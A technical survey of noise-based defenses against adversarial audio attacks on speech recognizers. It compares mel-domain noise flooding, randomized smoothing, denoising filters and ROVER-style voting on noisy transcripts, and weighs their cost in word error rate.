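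In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) call their version mel domain noise flooding, though it produces a transcript rather than flagging attacks. To get back to a waveform, they tried two vocoders, MelGAN and WaveGAN, which are networks that generate sound from a spectrogram. Both come from generative adversarial training, in which one network produces speech while another tries to tell it from real recordings.

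Instead of giving every band the same noise, they first measured where an attack puts its energy. They subtracted the mel spectrograms of 100 clean recordings from those of the same recordings under an untargeted L2 PGD attack and averaged the differences. The perturbations were strongest in the lower bands. If c_b is the average strength in band b, the defense replaces each spectrogram value m(b, t) with

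m(b, t) + N(0, σ√c_b)

so that the variance of the noise in each band is proportional to the strength of the attack there.

Vocoders leave audible artifacts, and DeepSpeech2 made more errors on resynthesized speech even without an attack. Mehlman and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate copy of the recognizer for each vocoder on 70% resynthesized and 30% ordinary recordings, all with added white noise. They compared this with randomized smoothing, using white noise at 15 dB and averaging the character probabilities over five noisy copies of each recording. They don't describe fine-tuning a recognizer for smoothing, so smoothing may have been at a disadvantage.

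The table gives WERs under untargeted PGD with 100 steps. In the 10-second example, an L2 norm of 1.5 corresponds to an SNR of about 23.5 dB, and 0.5 to about 33 dB. The WaveGAN rows come from 100 recordings and the others from 500. On those 100, the undefended recognizer's WERs were within about three points of those in the first row.

| Defense | No attack | L2, 1.5 | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
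| None | 11.0% | 87.9% | 57.1% | 115.4% |
| White noise on the waveform, five copies | 15.7% | 70.6% | 30.0% | 93.3% |
| MelGAN | 14.8% | 84.2% | 63.0% | 104.0% |
| MelGAN with noise | 16.0% | 52.4% | 31.0% | 65.6% |
| WaveGAN | 17.6% | 39.2% | 26.2% | 41.7% |
| WaveGAN with noise | 19.2% | 40.5% | 26.6% | 41.0% |

MelGAN with mel noise clearly beat waveform noise against larger perturbations, at about the same clean WER, but had no advantage against quieter ones. The same was true of targeted PGD attacks. At 20 dB, the WER was 54.0% with mel noise and 72.9% with waveform noise, while at 30 dB it was 29.2% with mel noise and 24.9% with waveform noise. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, waveform noise recovered more of the speaker's words, with a WER of 43.8% compared with 56.3% for mel noise. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that waveform noise overwhelms a perturbation much smaller than itself.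 Since an attacker usually wants to stay above 20 to 25 dB, mel noise helps mostly against perturbations near the limit of what a listener would notice.

### Whether the noise or the resynthesis does the work

With MelGAN, most of the improvement came from the noise. Converting the recording to a mel spectrogram and back lowered the WER under an attack of L2 size 1.5 by less than four points, and adding noise lowered it by another 32. With WaveGAN, adding noise never changed the WER under attack by much more than a point, and it raised the WER on clean speech by 1.6 points.

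Mehlman and colleagues suggest that adding noise gives WaveGAN little extra protection because its output already varies from run to run. Unlike MelGAN, WaveGAN takes a random vector as input along with the spectrogram, so the attacker gets a slightly different gradient at every step. If they are right, part of WaveGAN's protection comes from randomness, as it does with added noise, and an attacker who averages over many runs should be able to reduce it, as a later test does with the MelGAN version.

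That cannot be the whole explanation, because WaveGAN also helps when the attacker never computes a gradient through it. Żelasko and colleagues put WaveGAN in front of DeepSpeech2 and attacked only the recognizer. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, the WER under PGD fell from 97.5% to 38.4% without noise training, so the resynthesis itself must have removed much of the perturbation. On Espresso, WaveGAN and noise training together cut the WER under the attack by Qin and colleagues from about 100% to 15.8%. Adding white noise during transcription raised it slightly, to 18.3%, which agrees with what Mehlman's group found.

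When the attacker knew about the vocoder and attacked it jointly with the recognizer, much of the benefit disappeared. On the noise-trained DeepSpeech2, the WER under PGD rose from 32.1% to 76.7%. Under the attack by Qin and colleagues it rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, though the recognizer still did not output the attacker's phrase. It seems that resynthesis discards perturbations not designed to survive it, and that an attacker who can compute gradients through the conversion puts the perturbation's energy into what the spectrogram keeps. A defense against that attacker needs something the attacker cannot predict.

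The two groups disagree about how much WaveGAN's own randomness helps. Mehlman and colleagues measured a WER of 41.7% at the same limit with 100 attack steps, while Żelasko and colleagues measured 76.7% with only seven. One likely reason is that Mehlman's recognizer was trained on resynthesized speech, whereas the one in the joint attack was trained only on noisy speech.

Newer attacks are harder to remove in this way. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) introduces a perturbation aimed at speech tokenizers, which convert sound into discrete units for other models to process. A standard denoiser reduced the WER to mostly 7% to 16% for two earlier kinds of perturbation, but Whisper's WER on the new kind was still 96.8% after denoising. The best defense tested was AudioPure, which adds noise to the recording and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove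 noise. With AudioPure, the WER was 21.6% on average and 91.7% on the worst recording.

### Shaping the noise to one attack

The shaping curve in mel noise flooding came from an L2 attack. Against an L2 attack at 1.5, shaped noise gave a WER of 52.4%, compared with 64.0% for equal noise in every band. Against the L∞ attack at 0.01, equal noise did much better, with a WER of 25.8% compared with 65.6% for shaped noise. Mehlman and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not be best for every attack.

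The L∞ attack works better against shaped noise, with a WER of 65.6%, and the L2 attack works better against equal noise, with 64.0%. Shaping therefore did not help against an attacker who can choose between the two. This is probably because an L∞ limit pushes the attacker to change every sample by a similar amount, which spreads the energy over more frequencies, including high ones where the shaped noise is weak. The defender could measure a new curve for the L∞ attack, but the attacker could then move the energy again. Noise that follows the masking threshold has the same weakness, since it is strong only where one kind of attacker hides the perturbation.

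White noise at a fixed level leaves no such gap for an attacker to target, and it is the only option here with a direct proof of robustness to small changes in the waveform. The proof covers perturbations limited in L2 norm and requires many noisy copies, so it does not apply to versions that use only one. A similar proof for mel noise would cover changes to the spectrogram, which do not translate simply into changes to the sound.

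| Defense | Where the noise goes | Shape of the noise | Retraining | Proof for the waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise (Żelasko and colleagues; Joshi and colleagues) | Waveform | Equal at all frequencies | Optional; helps recognizers that tolerate noise poorly | Yes, in L2 norm, with many noisy copies |
| Masking-threshold noise (Mendes and Hogan) | Amplitude at each frequency | Proportional to the masking threshold | None | No, because the noise depends on the recording |
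| Mel noise with MelGAN (Mehlman and colleagues) | Mel spectrogram, before resynthesis | Variance follows the average spectrum of one attack | Fine-tuning on resynthesized speech | Not directly |

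## Keeping the recognizer accurate under its own noise

A defender who adds white noise chooses only the noise level σ. Doubling σ lets the noise mask a perturbation about twice as large, but it also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of every recording by 6 dB, and almost all recordings are untampered. If one command in a thousand is an attack, the defense causes extra recognition errors among the other 999.

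### What the noise costs

Olivier and Raj measured this cost on the test-clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, using one noisy copy of each recording and no attack. They also tried two remedies: fine-tuning the recognizer on noisy speech and filtering out the noise before transcription. The table gives the WERs.

| Recognizer and remedy | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
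| DeepSpeech2, none | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2, fine-tuned | – | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech2, filter | – | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSpeech2, both | – | 12% | 18% |
| Transformer, none | 5.7% | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, filter | – | 9.1% | 19% |

WER rises faster than the noise level. The first 0.01 of noise adds 17 points to DeepSpeech2's WER, and the second adds 36. For the Transformer, the increases are 6 and 23 points.

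The paper's text misprints both noise levels at ten times their true values. It reports an SNR of 10 to 14 dB for most recordings at the lower level and 7 to 11 dB at the higher one. Those ranges should be 6 dB apart but are only about 3 dB apart, so at least one is slightly off.

Olivier and Raj ran their attacks on only the first 100 recordings, which are harder than average under noise. With no remedy for the noise, DeepSpeech2 has a WER of 34% on them at σ = 0.01 and 72% at σ = 0.02. Without noise, however, its WER on them is 8%, slightly lower than on the full set.

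### Fine-tuning on noisy speech

For the first remedy, Olivier and Raj trained DeepSpeech2 on clean speech, then for one more epoch, a single pass through the 960 hours of training recordings, with Gaussian noise added at the σ they planned to use for the defense. They found that this worked at least as well as training on noisy speech from the start and took much less time. The extra epoch removed about nine tenths of the errors that the noise had added.

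Fine-tuning makes the recognizer worse at transcribing recordings without added noise. On the first 100 such recordings, its WER was 12% after training at σ = 0.01 and 13% after training at σ = 0.02, compared with 8% before. The version trained at 0.01 did slightly better with the noise (11%) than without it. A defender who wants to turn the noise off for trusted recordings therefore has to keep the original recognizer as well. Changing σ later probably means fine-tuning again, since Olivier and Raj always trained and transcribed at the same noise level.

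Fine-tuning may also help less when the recognizer is already weak. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) trained Whisper models on noisy Javanese speech. For the smallest model, the training raised the WER on clean recordings from 60.4% to 65.1% and lowered the WER only at an SNR of 5 dB or less. At 10 dB, close to the level a defender would use, the noise-trained model was still slightly worse, at 73.2% compared with 72.2%.

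### Filtering the noise out again

A defender who cannot retrain the recognizer can try to clean up each noisy copy before transcribing it. Olivier and Raj tried several standard speech enhancement methods and got the best results from a filter that Scalart and Filho described in 1996. It relies on the a priori SNR, which in this context means the estimated ratio of speech power to noise power at one frequency in one short window. In its usual form, the filter works as follows:

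1. Cut the noisy recording into short overlapping windows and compute the amplitude |Y(t, k)| and the phase at each frequency k in each window t.
2. Find the noise power λ. A denoiser normally has to estimate it, for example from pauses in the speech, but a defender who added white noise can calculate it from σ.
3. Estimate the a priori SNR by combining the cleaned-up amplitude |Ŝ| from the previous window with the new measurement: ξ(t, k) = β · |Ŝ(t−1, k)|² / λ + (1 − β) · max(|Y(t, k)|² / λ − 1, 0).
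4. Multiply the amplitude by G = ξ / (1 + ξ), keep the phase, and convert the result back to sound.

G is 0.99 where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, so the sound passes almost unchanged. G falls to 0.5 where their power is equal, and to 0.09 where the speech has a tenth of the noise's power.

The weight β, often 0.98, keeps the filter from reacting to chance peaks in the noise. In about 2% of the places where there is no speech, the measured power is at least four times the average noise power. If the filter used only the current window, a peak of four times the average would give ξ = 3 and G = 0.75, and the listener would hear a short chirp. With β = 0.98 and a silent previous window, the formula gives ξ = 0.06 and G ≈ 0.06, so the peak almost disappears. Unfortunately, the start of a faint consonant with the same power almost disappears too.

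This may be one reason the filter removed only about half of the errors that the noise added. Olivier and Raj also tried SEGAN, a neural denoiser, which did worse. They attributed this to its training on real-world noises instead of Gaussian noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise might do better, but they doubted it would beat the filter, since SEGAN's reported advantage over simple filters was with complex noise.

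Combining the two remedies gave WERs of 12% and 18%, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone, even though Olivier and Raj trained this version on filtered audio. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the filter only weakens parts of the noisy recording, which a fine-tuned network can learn to do itself, and the network cannot recover any speech the filter removes. Olivier and Raj recommend the filter only when retraining is not an option.

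Denoising the audio can make newer recognizers less accurate. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested four recognizers with and without a neural denoiser called MetricGAN+. They used recordings of 500 mock medical consultations, plus nine noisy versions of each, and scored the transcripts with a form of WER that ignores differences such as "5 mg" versus "five milligrams". The denoiser raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recognizer and recording condition. With the strongest white noise, the error rate rose from 16.2% to 51.1% for Whisper large-v3 and from 11.2% to 57.8% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. They suggest that these recognizers have learned to cope with noise, and that the denoiser either removes cues they need or leaves distortions they have not learned to handle. MetricGAN+ was the only denoiser they tested, and the 1996 filter might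 do better, but a defender should measure the WER with and without it.

### Attacks on the denoiser

A neural denoiser also gives the attacker a second network to exploit. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four denoisers with PGD. At each step they changed the perturbation to make the denoiser's output less intelligible, then reduced it to at least 12 dB below the masking threshold. They could make all four denoisers output gibberish, even from almost noiseless recordings. FullSubNet+ often resisted, but only because its gradients became too large for the attack to use, and attackers are known to get around this kind of protection.

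Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then listened to samples from the other three. They could make out almost none of the words in the denoised versions of attacked recordings. When they had to tell attacked recordings from the originals, they were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise as a defense, adding it to the attacked recording before running the denoiser, as a defender would in randomized smoothing. The noise gave reasonable protection, but only at levels that also harmed the denoiser's normal performance. The attacker had not prepared for the noise, so the real protection is probably weaker.

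A more ambitious attacker may want the denoiser to output a different sentence. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) does this with perturbations about 13 dB below the recording. Whisper's transcripts of the denoised speech had a WER of only 20% against the attacker's sentence. The WER rose to 45% at 21 dB, and the attack failed at 32 dB. The successful perturbations are much louder than those that sufficed against an undefended DeepSpeech2, which were 27 dB below the recording, so an attacker who can target the recognizer directly has little reason to use this method.

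A diffusion denoiser, which draws new random numbers at every step, was harder for the attacker to control. Its output had a WER of 80% against the attacker's sentence, even though the perturbation was only about 8 dB quieter than the recording. Some of this resistance came from the randomness, since fixing the random numbers lowered the WER against the attacker's sentence from 47% to 27% in attacks with no limit on loudness.

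Makarov and colleagues point out that traditional filters are hardly flexible enough to change what a sentence means. That should apply to the a priori SNR filter, which can only reduce each frequency component, so it is a safer choice than a neural denoiser. However, the filter lets strong components through almost unchanged, so it offers no protection against a perturbation much stronger than the defender's noise.

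### Whether newer recognizers pay less

Recent recognizers handle noise far better than DeepSpeech2 did, at least on clearly read speech. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) tests two Whisper models on 200 audiobook recordings with white noise. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) tests two NVIDIA recognizers on LibriSpeech with music and recorded noises. The table gives the WERs.

| SNR | Whisper Small, white noise | Whisper large-v3, white noise | Canary-1B-v2, music and noises | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, music and noises |
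|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no noise | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 10 dB | 7.9% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 dB | 12.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 0 dB | 27.7% | 15.3% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

At σ = 0.02, an SNR of roughly 7 to 11 dB, DeepSpeech2 lost 53 points and the older Transformer lost 29. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 (2023) lost less than one point at 10 dB and about three at 5 dB. The gap is too wide for an error of a few decibels in the older SNR figures to matter. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) also reports that Gaussian noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER. The NVIDIA recognizers did better still, but music and everyday noises, unlike white noise, leave gaps in time and frequency where speech can be heard.

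Added noise reduces accuracy more for small models and difficult recordings. Whisper Small lost three points at 10 dB, and the even smaller base model lost about six at σ = 0.02. On the medical consultations that Chondhekar and colleagues recorded, white noise with an amplitude of 0.017 (probably its standard deviation, and so close to σ = 0.02) added 9.7 points to the error rate of Whisper large-v3. Parrotlet-a, a recognizer their own company built for Indian medical English, had the lowest error rate at this noise level, 7.7%.

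### Who bears the cost

An average WER can hide large differences between speakers. Because σ is the same for everyone, the noise does more damage to quiet voices. A person who speaks at half the amplitude of the speaker in the 10-second example has an SNR of 3 dB at σ = 0.02, instead of 9 dB. The defender could amplify quiet recordings before adding the noise, but that is equivalent to adding weaker noise to the original, so the noise level would depend on the recording, which undermines the usual proofs. Setting the volume once for each microphone avoids this problem.

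The defender's noise also raises the WER more in noisy rooms, because it adds to the noise already there. Suppose the defender adds noise at 5 dB and uses Whisper large-v3. In a quiet room, the WER rises by about 3 points, from 4.2% to 7.3%. If the room already has white noise at 5 dB, the WER starts at 7.3%, and the defender's noise lowers the SNR to 2 dB. Interpolating between the figures in the table gives a WER of about 12%, an increase of nearly 5 points. This is a rough estimate, because real room noise is rarely white.

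There is less evidence about accents. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions in several English accents, reports that white noise raised the error rates of all three recognizers tested on it, but this doesn't show that noise affects some accents more than others. Chondhekar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rai and colleagues, which found that denoising can introduce or increase demographic bias. The Javanese results suggest that noise harms recognition more for speakers of poorly supported languages. The smallest Whisper model lost about 12 points at 10 dB before noise training, though its size partly explains the loss.

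### Choosing the noise level

A defender can start with the highest WER that users would accept when nobody is attacking, and work back to σ:

1. Collect transcribed recordings from the people and places the system will serve. Include quiet speakers, noisy rooms and the main accents, and keep some recordings aside for a final check.
2. Set a maximum WER for the whole collection and for each group.
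3. Try a series of noise levels about 3 dB apart, such as 0.005, 0.007, 0.01, 0.014 and 0.02. At each level, run the complete defense, including any filter or voting, and fine-tune a separate recognizer for each level if fine-tuning is part of the plan.
4. Find the highest σ at which every group stays within its limit, with a margin for sampling error.
5. Attack the system at that σ and at lower ones, and keep the level that leaves the fewest errors under attack. The highest affordable level is not always the best, since the base Whisper model made more errors under PGD at σ = 0.03 than at 0.02.
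6. Check the chosen level on the recordings kept aside. If it gives too little protection, look for a recognizer that tolerates more noise before raising the limit.

The defender should compare recognizers by their WERs under the planned noise, because the most accurate one on clean speech may not be the most accurate in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports such a reversal in a task where systems judge whether a spoken sentence is positive or negative. Gemini was 2 points more accurate than a Whisper-based system on clean recordings, but 5.6 points less accurate when a babble of voices was as loud as the speaker.

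If published SNR results exist for a recognizer, they give a starting point. The noise level for a given SNR is

σ = r / 10^(SNR/20)

where r is the typical size of a speech sample, 0.056 in the 10-second example. Suppose the defender will accept one extra point of WER. Whisper large-v3 stays within that limit at 10 dB, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.018. Whisper Small loses three points at 10 dB but only 0.1 at 20 dB, so its limit lies somewhere between σ = 0.0056 and 0.018.

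At σ = 0.01, DeepSpeech2 exceeds a 15% limit with no remedy (27%) or with the filter (17%), but meets it after fine-tuning (11%). At σ = 0.02, the fine-tuned recognizer slightly exceeds the limit at 16%, but voting over 16 noisy transcripts lowers this to 12%.

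## Combining many noisy transcripts into one

A defender who runs the recognizer on 16 noisy copies of a recording gets 16 transcripts and has to combine them into one. This step is easy in image classification, where randomized smoothing began, because the classifier gives each noisy copy one label from a fixed list and the defender returns the most common label. With ten labels and 100 copies, some label must appear at least ten times.

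Speech has no such list. "Turn the kitchen lights off" is 27 characters long, and DeepSpeech2 can output 28 different characters, so there are 28²⁷, or about 10³⁹, possible strings of that length. Almost all are gibberish, but a great many are close to the correct transcript. Olivier and Raj report that even with their most stable recognizers and with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so there was no most common one to return.

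### One transcript, or a vote on whole sentences

The simplest strategy is to return a single noisy transcript without voting, as Żelasko and colleagues did. This requires only one run of the recognizer, but the transcript includes whatever errors that draw of noise causes.

A majority vote on whole sentences works only if the correct sentence comes up repeatedly. If the recognizer gets each word wrong independently with probability w, it gets a 20-word sentence entirely right with probability (1 − w)²⁰. For DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.01, with a WER of 27%, that is about one transcript in 540. Olivier and Raj estimate that a reliable sentence vote would take thousands of runs.

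The same arithmetic suggests that their observation does not hold for every sentence. With a WER of 11%, their fine-tuned DeepSpeech2 should transcribe a 20-word sentence perfectly in about 10% of copies. Whisper large-v3, with a WER of 5% at 10 dB, should do so in 36% of copies and get a five-word command right in 77%. A sentence vote may therefore be good enough for short commands with a recent recognizer.

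### Averaging the scores before decoding

Adding noise does not change the length of a recording, so DeepSpeech2's character scores form a table of the same size for every noisy copy. The defender can average the tables entry by entry and decode the result once, without aligning words. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

The problem with averaging scores is that they have no upper limit. Suppose 15 of 16 copies score "k" above "c" by 2 at some time step, and one copy scores "c" above "k" by 40. The average lead of "k" is (15 × 2 − 40) / 16, or about −0.6, so a single copy outweighs the other 15. Olivier and Raj note that attackers can craft perturbations that produce very large scores. Averaging probabilities, as Mehlman and colleagues did, limits the damage because no copy can contribute more than 1. In the example, "k" would then have the higher average probability,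 at about 83%.

A second weakness comes from how CTC recognizers distribute probability over time. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) describes their output as peaky and dominated by the blank symbol. If noise moves a letter's short peak by a time step from one copy to the next, the blank may have the highest average at every step, and the letter is then missing from the combined transcript.

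Averaging is harder with a Transformer because each token's score depends on the earlier tokens. Once the transcripts of two noisy copies differ, their later scores refer to different sentences. The defender can avoid this by averaging the scores at every step and making all copies continue from the token with the highest average score. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) describes this kind of averaging as viable when the recognizers share a vocabulary, which is always true when the same recognizer processes every copy.

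### ROVER

Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction (ROVER) votes on words instead of sentences. Fiscus introduced it in 1997 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, to combine the outputs of different recognizers. The best two recognizers in that year's NIST test had similar WERs (44.9% and 45.1%), but in about 1,500 of the 5,919 segments with errors, only one of the two was wrong. Voting among five recognizers lowered the WER to 39.7%. Olivier and Raj use ROVER to combine noisy transcripts from a single recognizer.

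ROVER first lines up the transcripts in a word network, a row of slots that each hold the competing words for one position, and then votes in each slot:

1. Take the first transcript as the base network, with one word per slot.
2. Align the second transcript with the base, using the fewest or cheapest substitutions, insertions and deletions. This is the same calculation that gives the WER.
3. Merge the two. A matching word adds a vote to its slot, and a different word enters the slot as a rival. If the second transcript has no word for a slot, it adds a null, which is a vote for no word. If it has an extra word, ROVER opens a new slot and gives it one null for each transcript merged earlier.
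4. Align and merge the remaining transcripts in the same way, one at a time.
5. In each slot, choose the entry with the most votes. If the null wins, write nothing.

Suppose the speaker said "turn the kitchen lights off" and five noisy copies gave these transcripts:

| Transcript | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | burn | the | kitchen | lights | off |
| B | turn | a | kitchen | lights | off |
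| C | turn | the | chicken | lights | off |
| D | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |
| E | turn | the | kitchen | lights | (null) |
| Winner | turn, 4–1 | the, 4–1 | kitchen, 4–1 | lights, 4–1 | off, 4–1 |

All five transcripts are different, so a sentence vote ends in a five-way tie, and whichever transcript it returns has a WER of 20%. The word vote recovers the whole sentence, even though every transcript contains an error. If a sixth transcript had ended in "off now", ROVER would have added a sixth slot with one vote for "now" and five nulls, and the output would have left out the extra word.

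Word timings help align the transcripts. Suppose another copy is transcribed as "turn the chicken off". Edit distance alone can't settle whether "chicken" replaces "kitchen", with "lights" missing, or replaces "lights", with "kitchen" missing, because both alignments take two edits. If the recognizer also reports when each word was spoken, ROVER can put "chicken" in the slot whose words occur at the same time.

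ROVER does not always find the best alignment. *LV-ROVER* (Stuner, Chatelain and Paquet, 2017) notes that optimal alignment of many sequences is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. ROVER instead aligns the transcripts one at a time, which makes the result depend on their order. *Automatic Quality Estimation for ASR System Combination* (2017) gives an example with three transcripts where a bad order causes an error that a better order avoids, and proposes ranking the transcripts by estimated quality. Ranking matters most when one input is known to be better than the rest. Noisy copies of one recording are equally good on average, so a defender has little reason to prefer any of them as the base.

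Ties are also a problem when there are few voters. In Fiscus's development test with three recognizers, about 5,300 of some 30,000 word votes ended in a tie, which ROVER broke arbitrarily. Using the recognizers' confidence scores for each word broke the ties and lowered the WER from 43.5% to 40.7%. In the final test with five recognizers, confidence scores lowered the WER by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Olivier and Raj tried confidence scores with 16 noisy copies and found no benefit, so their defense only counts votes. This also prevents one transcript with very high confidence scores from dominating the result.

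### When most copies share a mistake

*MOVER* (2025), which combines transcripts of meetings, explains the idea behind ROVER as each system having different error patterns. Noisy copies differ only in their noise, and they go through the same network. If "kitchen" is hard to make out in a recording, several copies may get it wrong in the same way:

- turn the chicken lights off
- turn the chicken light off
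- burn the chicken lights off
- turn the kitchen lights off
- turn a kitchen lights off

The word vote corrects "burn", "a" and "light", but "chicken" beats "kitchen" three votes to two. The result is "turn the chicken lights off", even though the fourth transcript was perfect. Fiscus also found cases in which several wrong recognizers outvoted the only correct one.

When the wrong word is the most common choice under noise, adding more copies makes it more likely to win the vote. If each copy has a 60% chance of wrongly giving "chicken" and otherwise gives "kitchen", "chicken" wins the vote 68% of the time with 5 copies, 79% with 15 and about 93% with 51. An attacker who wants a particular word in the transcript only has to make it the most common choice under noise.

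One way to keep more information is to include each copy's second and third choices too. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* does this for different recognizers by merging networks of alternative words with their probabilities, and reports a WER 0.3 points lower than standard ROVER's. In the example, the copies transcribed as "chicken" might have had "kitchen" as a close second. However, this also gives copies transcribed with high confidence more weight than those transcribed with low confidence.

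### Returning the transcript closest to the others

Instead of building a new sentence, the defender can choose the noisy transcript with the smallest total distance to the others:

t* = the transcript tᵢ that minimizes Σⱼ d(tᵢ, tⱼ)

Here d can be the number of word edits between two transcripts. A proof technique called center smoothing starts from a similar idea. The chosen sentence is always one that the recognizer produced, whereas ROVER picks each word without regard to its neighbors and can join words from different transcripts into a sentence that makes no sense.

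The drawback is that the defender can never do better than the best copy. In the first example, any two of the five transcripts are two edits apart, so they all tie and the result has one wrong word. In the second, the closest transcript is "turn the chicken lights off", which has the same error as ROVER's output.

*CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY* (Pavlichenko, Stelmakh and Ustalov, 2021) compared merging with selection on transcripts typed by people. Seven paid workers transcribed each recording in several parts of LibriSpeech. On test-clean, a randomly chosen worker's transcript had a WER of 18.9%, and ROVER reduced this to 7.3%. RASA and HRRASA, which *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (2023) describes as selecting an existing transcript instead of merging several, reached 8.6%. Always choosing the best of the seven, which requires knowing the correct transcript, would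 have given 4.3%.

Selection has also worked well with Whisper. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, sampled several transcripts of the same audio from the model and returned the one most similar to the rest. For Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech, using four transcripts cut the WER from 3.6% to 3.1%, and using 16 cut it to 2.9%. With recorded background noise at 10 dB, using 64 cut it from 4.9% to 3.5%. Two methods that instead ranked the transcripts with the help of a language model did no better than Whisper's normal output.

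These transcripts came from random choices in the decoder, not from noisy copies of the audio, so the gains may not carry over to a defense. Jinnai could not get useful variety from Wav2Vec 2.0, because its CTC probabilities are so peaked that random choices nearly always give the same text. Adding noise to the audio has the advantage of producing variety with either type of recognizer.

On recordings of meetings with background noise, selection raised the WER from 38.0% to 56.8%. Jinnai attributes the increase to utterances of fewer than six words. The similarity measure was BLEU, a machine translation score that counts matching runs of words, and one different word can reduce the score of a very short utterance to zero. Many voice commands are this short, so a defender should probably measure similarity by counting word edits instead. Jinnai also warns that selection cannot correct a bias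 that all the transcripts share, such as a tendency to leave words out.

### The gain on speech that nobody has attacked

Olivier and Raj compared the voting strategies on LibriSpeech test-clean, using DeepSpeech2 without fine-tuning or filtering. They did not test selection of the closest transcript.

| Strategy | Noisy copies | WER, σ = 0.01 | WER, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1 | 27% | 63% |
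| Majority of whole sentences | 100 | 27% | 69% |
| Averaged scores | 100 | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER | 8 | 21% | 52% |
| ROVER | 16 | 20% | 50% |
| ROVER | 32 | 20% | 50% |

ROVER with eight copies beat both other methods with 100. At the higher noise level, the sentence vote was six points worse than no vote. Olivier and Raj don't explain this. Perhaps the few transcripts that came up more than once were empty or very short, since two copies are more likely to both produce an empty transcript than the same 20 words.

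If errors were independent from copy to copy, at least half of 16 copies would get a given word wrong only about 4% of the time at σ = 0.01, and ROVER should cut the WER from 27% to 4% or less. In the table, ROVER cut the WER only to 20%, and doubling the number of copies to 32 brought no further gain. Most of the errors must therefore come from words that the recognizer gets wrong in most copies. Voting removed over 60% of the seven human transcribers' errors because their mistakes were more varied.

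ROVER can also be combined with the remedies for noise:

| Recognizer and remedy | σ = 0.01, one copy | σ = 0.01, ROVER with 16 | σ = 0.02, one copy | σ = 0.02, ROVER with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, filter | 17% | 14% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSpeech2, fine-tuned | 11% | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| Transformer, filter | 9.1% | 8.1% | 19% | 15% |

Voting usually removes about a fifth of the remaining errors, so it cannot replace a recognizer that tolerates noise. Fine-tuning alone helps DeepSpeech2 far more than ROVER alone does. With both, the WER at σ = 0.01 is 9%, about the same as the original recognizer's 9.7% without noise. At σ = 0.02, the WER with both is still a little over two points higher than that 9.7%. These gains are for recordings that have not been attacked, and voting helps much less in Olivier and Raj's results under attack.

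### What voting costs

Transcribing 16 copies takes 16 times as much computation as transcribing one. Olivier and Raj found that a graphics card can usually process them together in one batch, so the user waits little longer than for one copy, but the operator still pays for the extra computation.

ROVER's running time is negligible with 16 copies but grows faster than the number of copies, probably because each new transcript has to be aligned with a network that has more slots and more rival words. If the work for each merge grew in proportion to the number of transcripts already merged, going from 16 to 50 copies would take about ten times as long. Olivier and Raj considered more than 50 copies impractical, and the public version of ROVER accepts at most 50 by default. This limit hardly matters for accuracy, since 32 copies did no better than 16, but it matters more for proofs, which need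 thousands of copies.

Stuner and colleagues devised a faster version for handwriting, which they used with 454 networks. It takes a vote on the number of words in the line, discards every transcript with a different number, and lines up the rest by position. It then prefers words that appear in a dictionary. This could work poorly on noisy speech, where transcripts often lose or gain words. In the first worked example, it would discard transcript E. It would also keep a transcript that had lost one word and gained another elsewhere, even though some of its words would be in the wrong positions.

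Selecting the closest transcript requires comparing every pair, or 120 pairs for 16 copies and 2,016 for 64. Jinnai suggests starting with a few transcripts, doubling the number, and stopping when the selected transcript no longer changes. A defender could do the same with noisy copies and save most of the computation on easy recordings.

### Recognizers without reliable word timings

DeepSpeech2 links each character to a time step, so Olivier and Raj could get accurate word timings from it. Their Transformer has no such link, so they matched each word to the stretch of audio with the largest attention weight when the network produced that word. They found this less precise, which may be one reason voting removed only 11% of the Transformer's errors at σ = 0.01.

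Whisper's word timings also come from attention. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) compares them with human-marked word boundaries in TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud. The timings were off by an average of 97 ms when Whisper had the correct text, and by 148 ms when Whisper large-v3 had to transcribe the words itself. A short word such as "the" can take less time than that to say. Training a version of the model on human-marked boundaries cut the error to about 11 ms. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, improved the timings without training by using only the parts of the attention mechanism that track words well.

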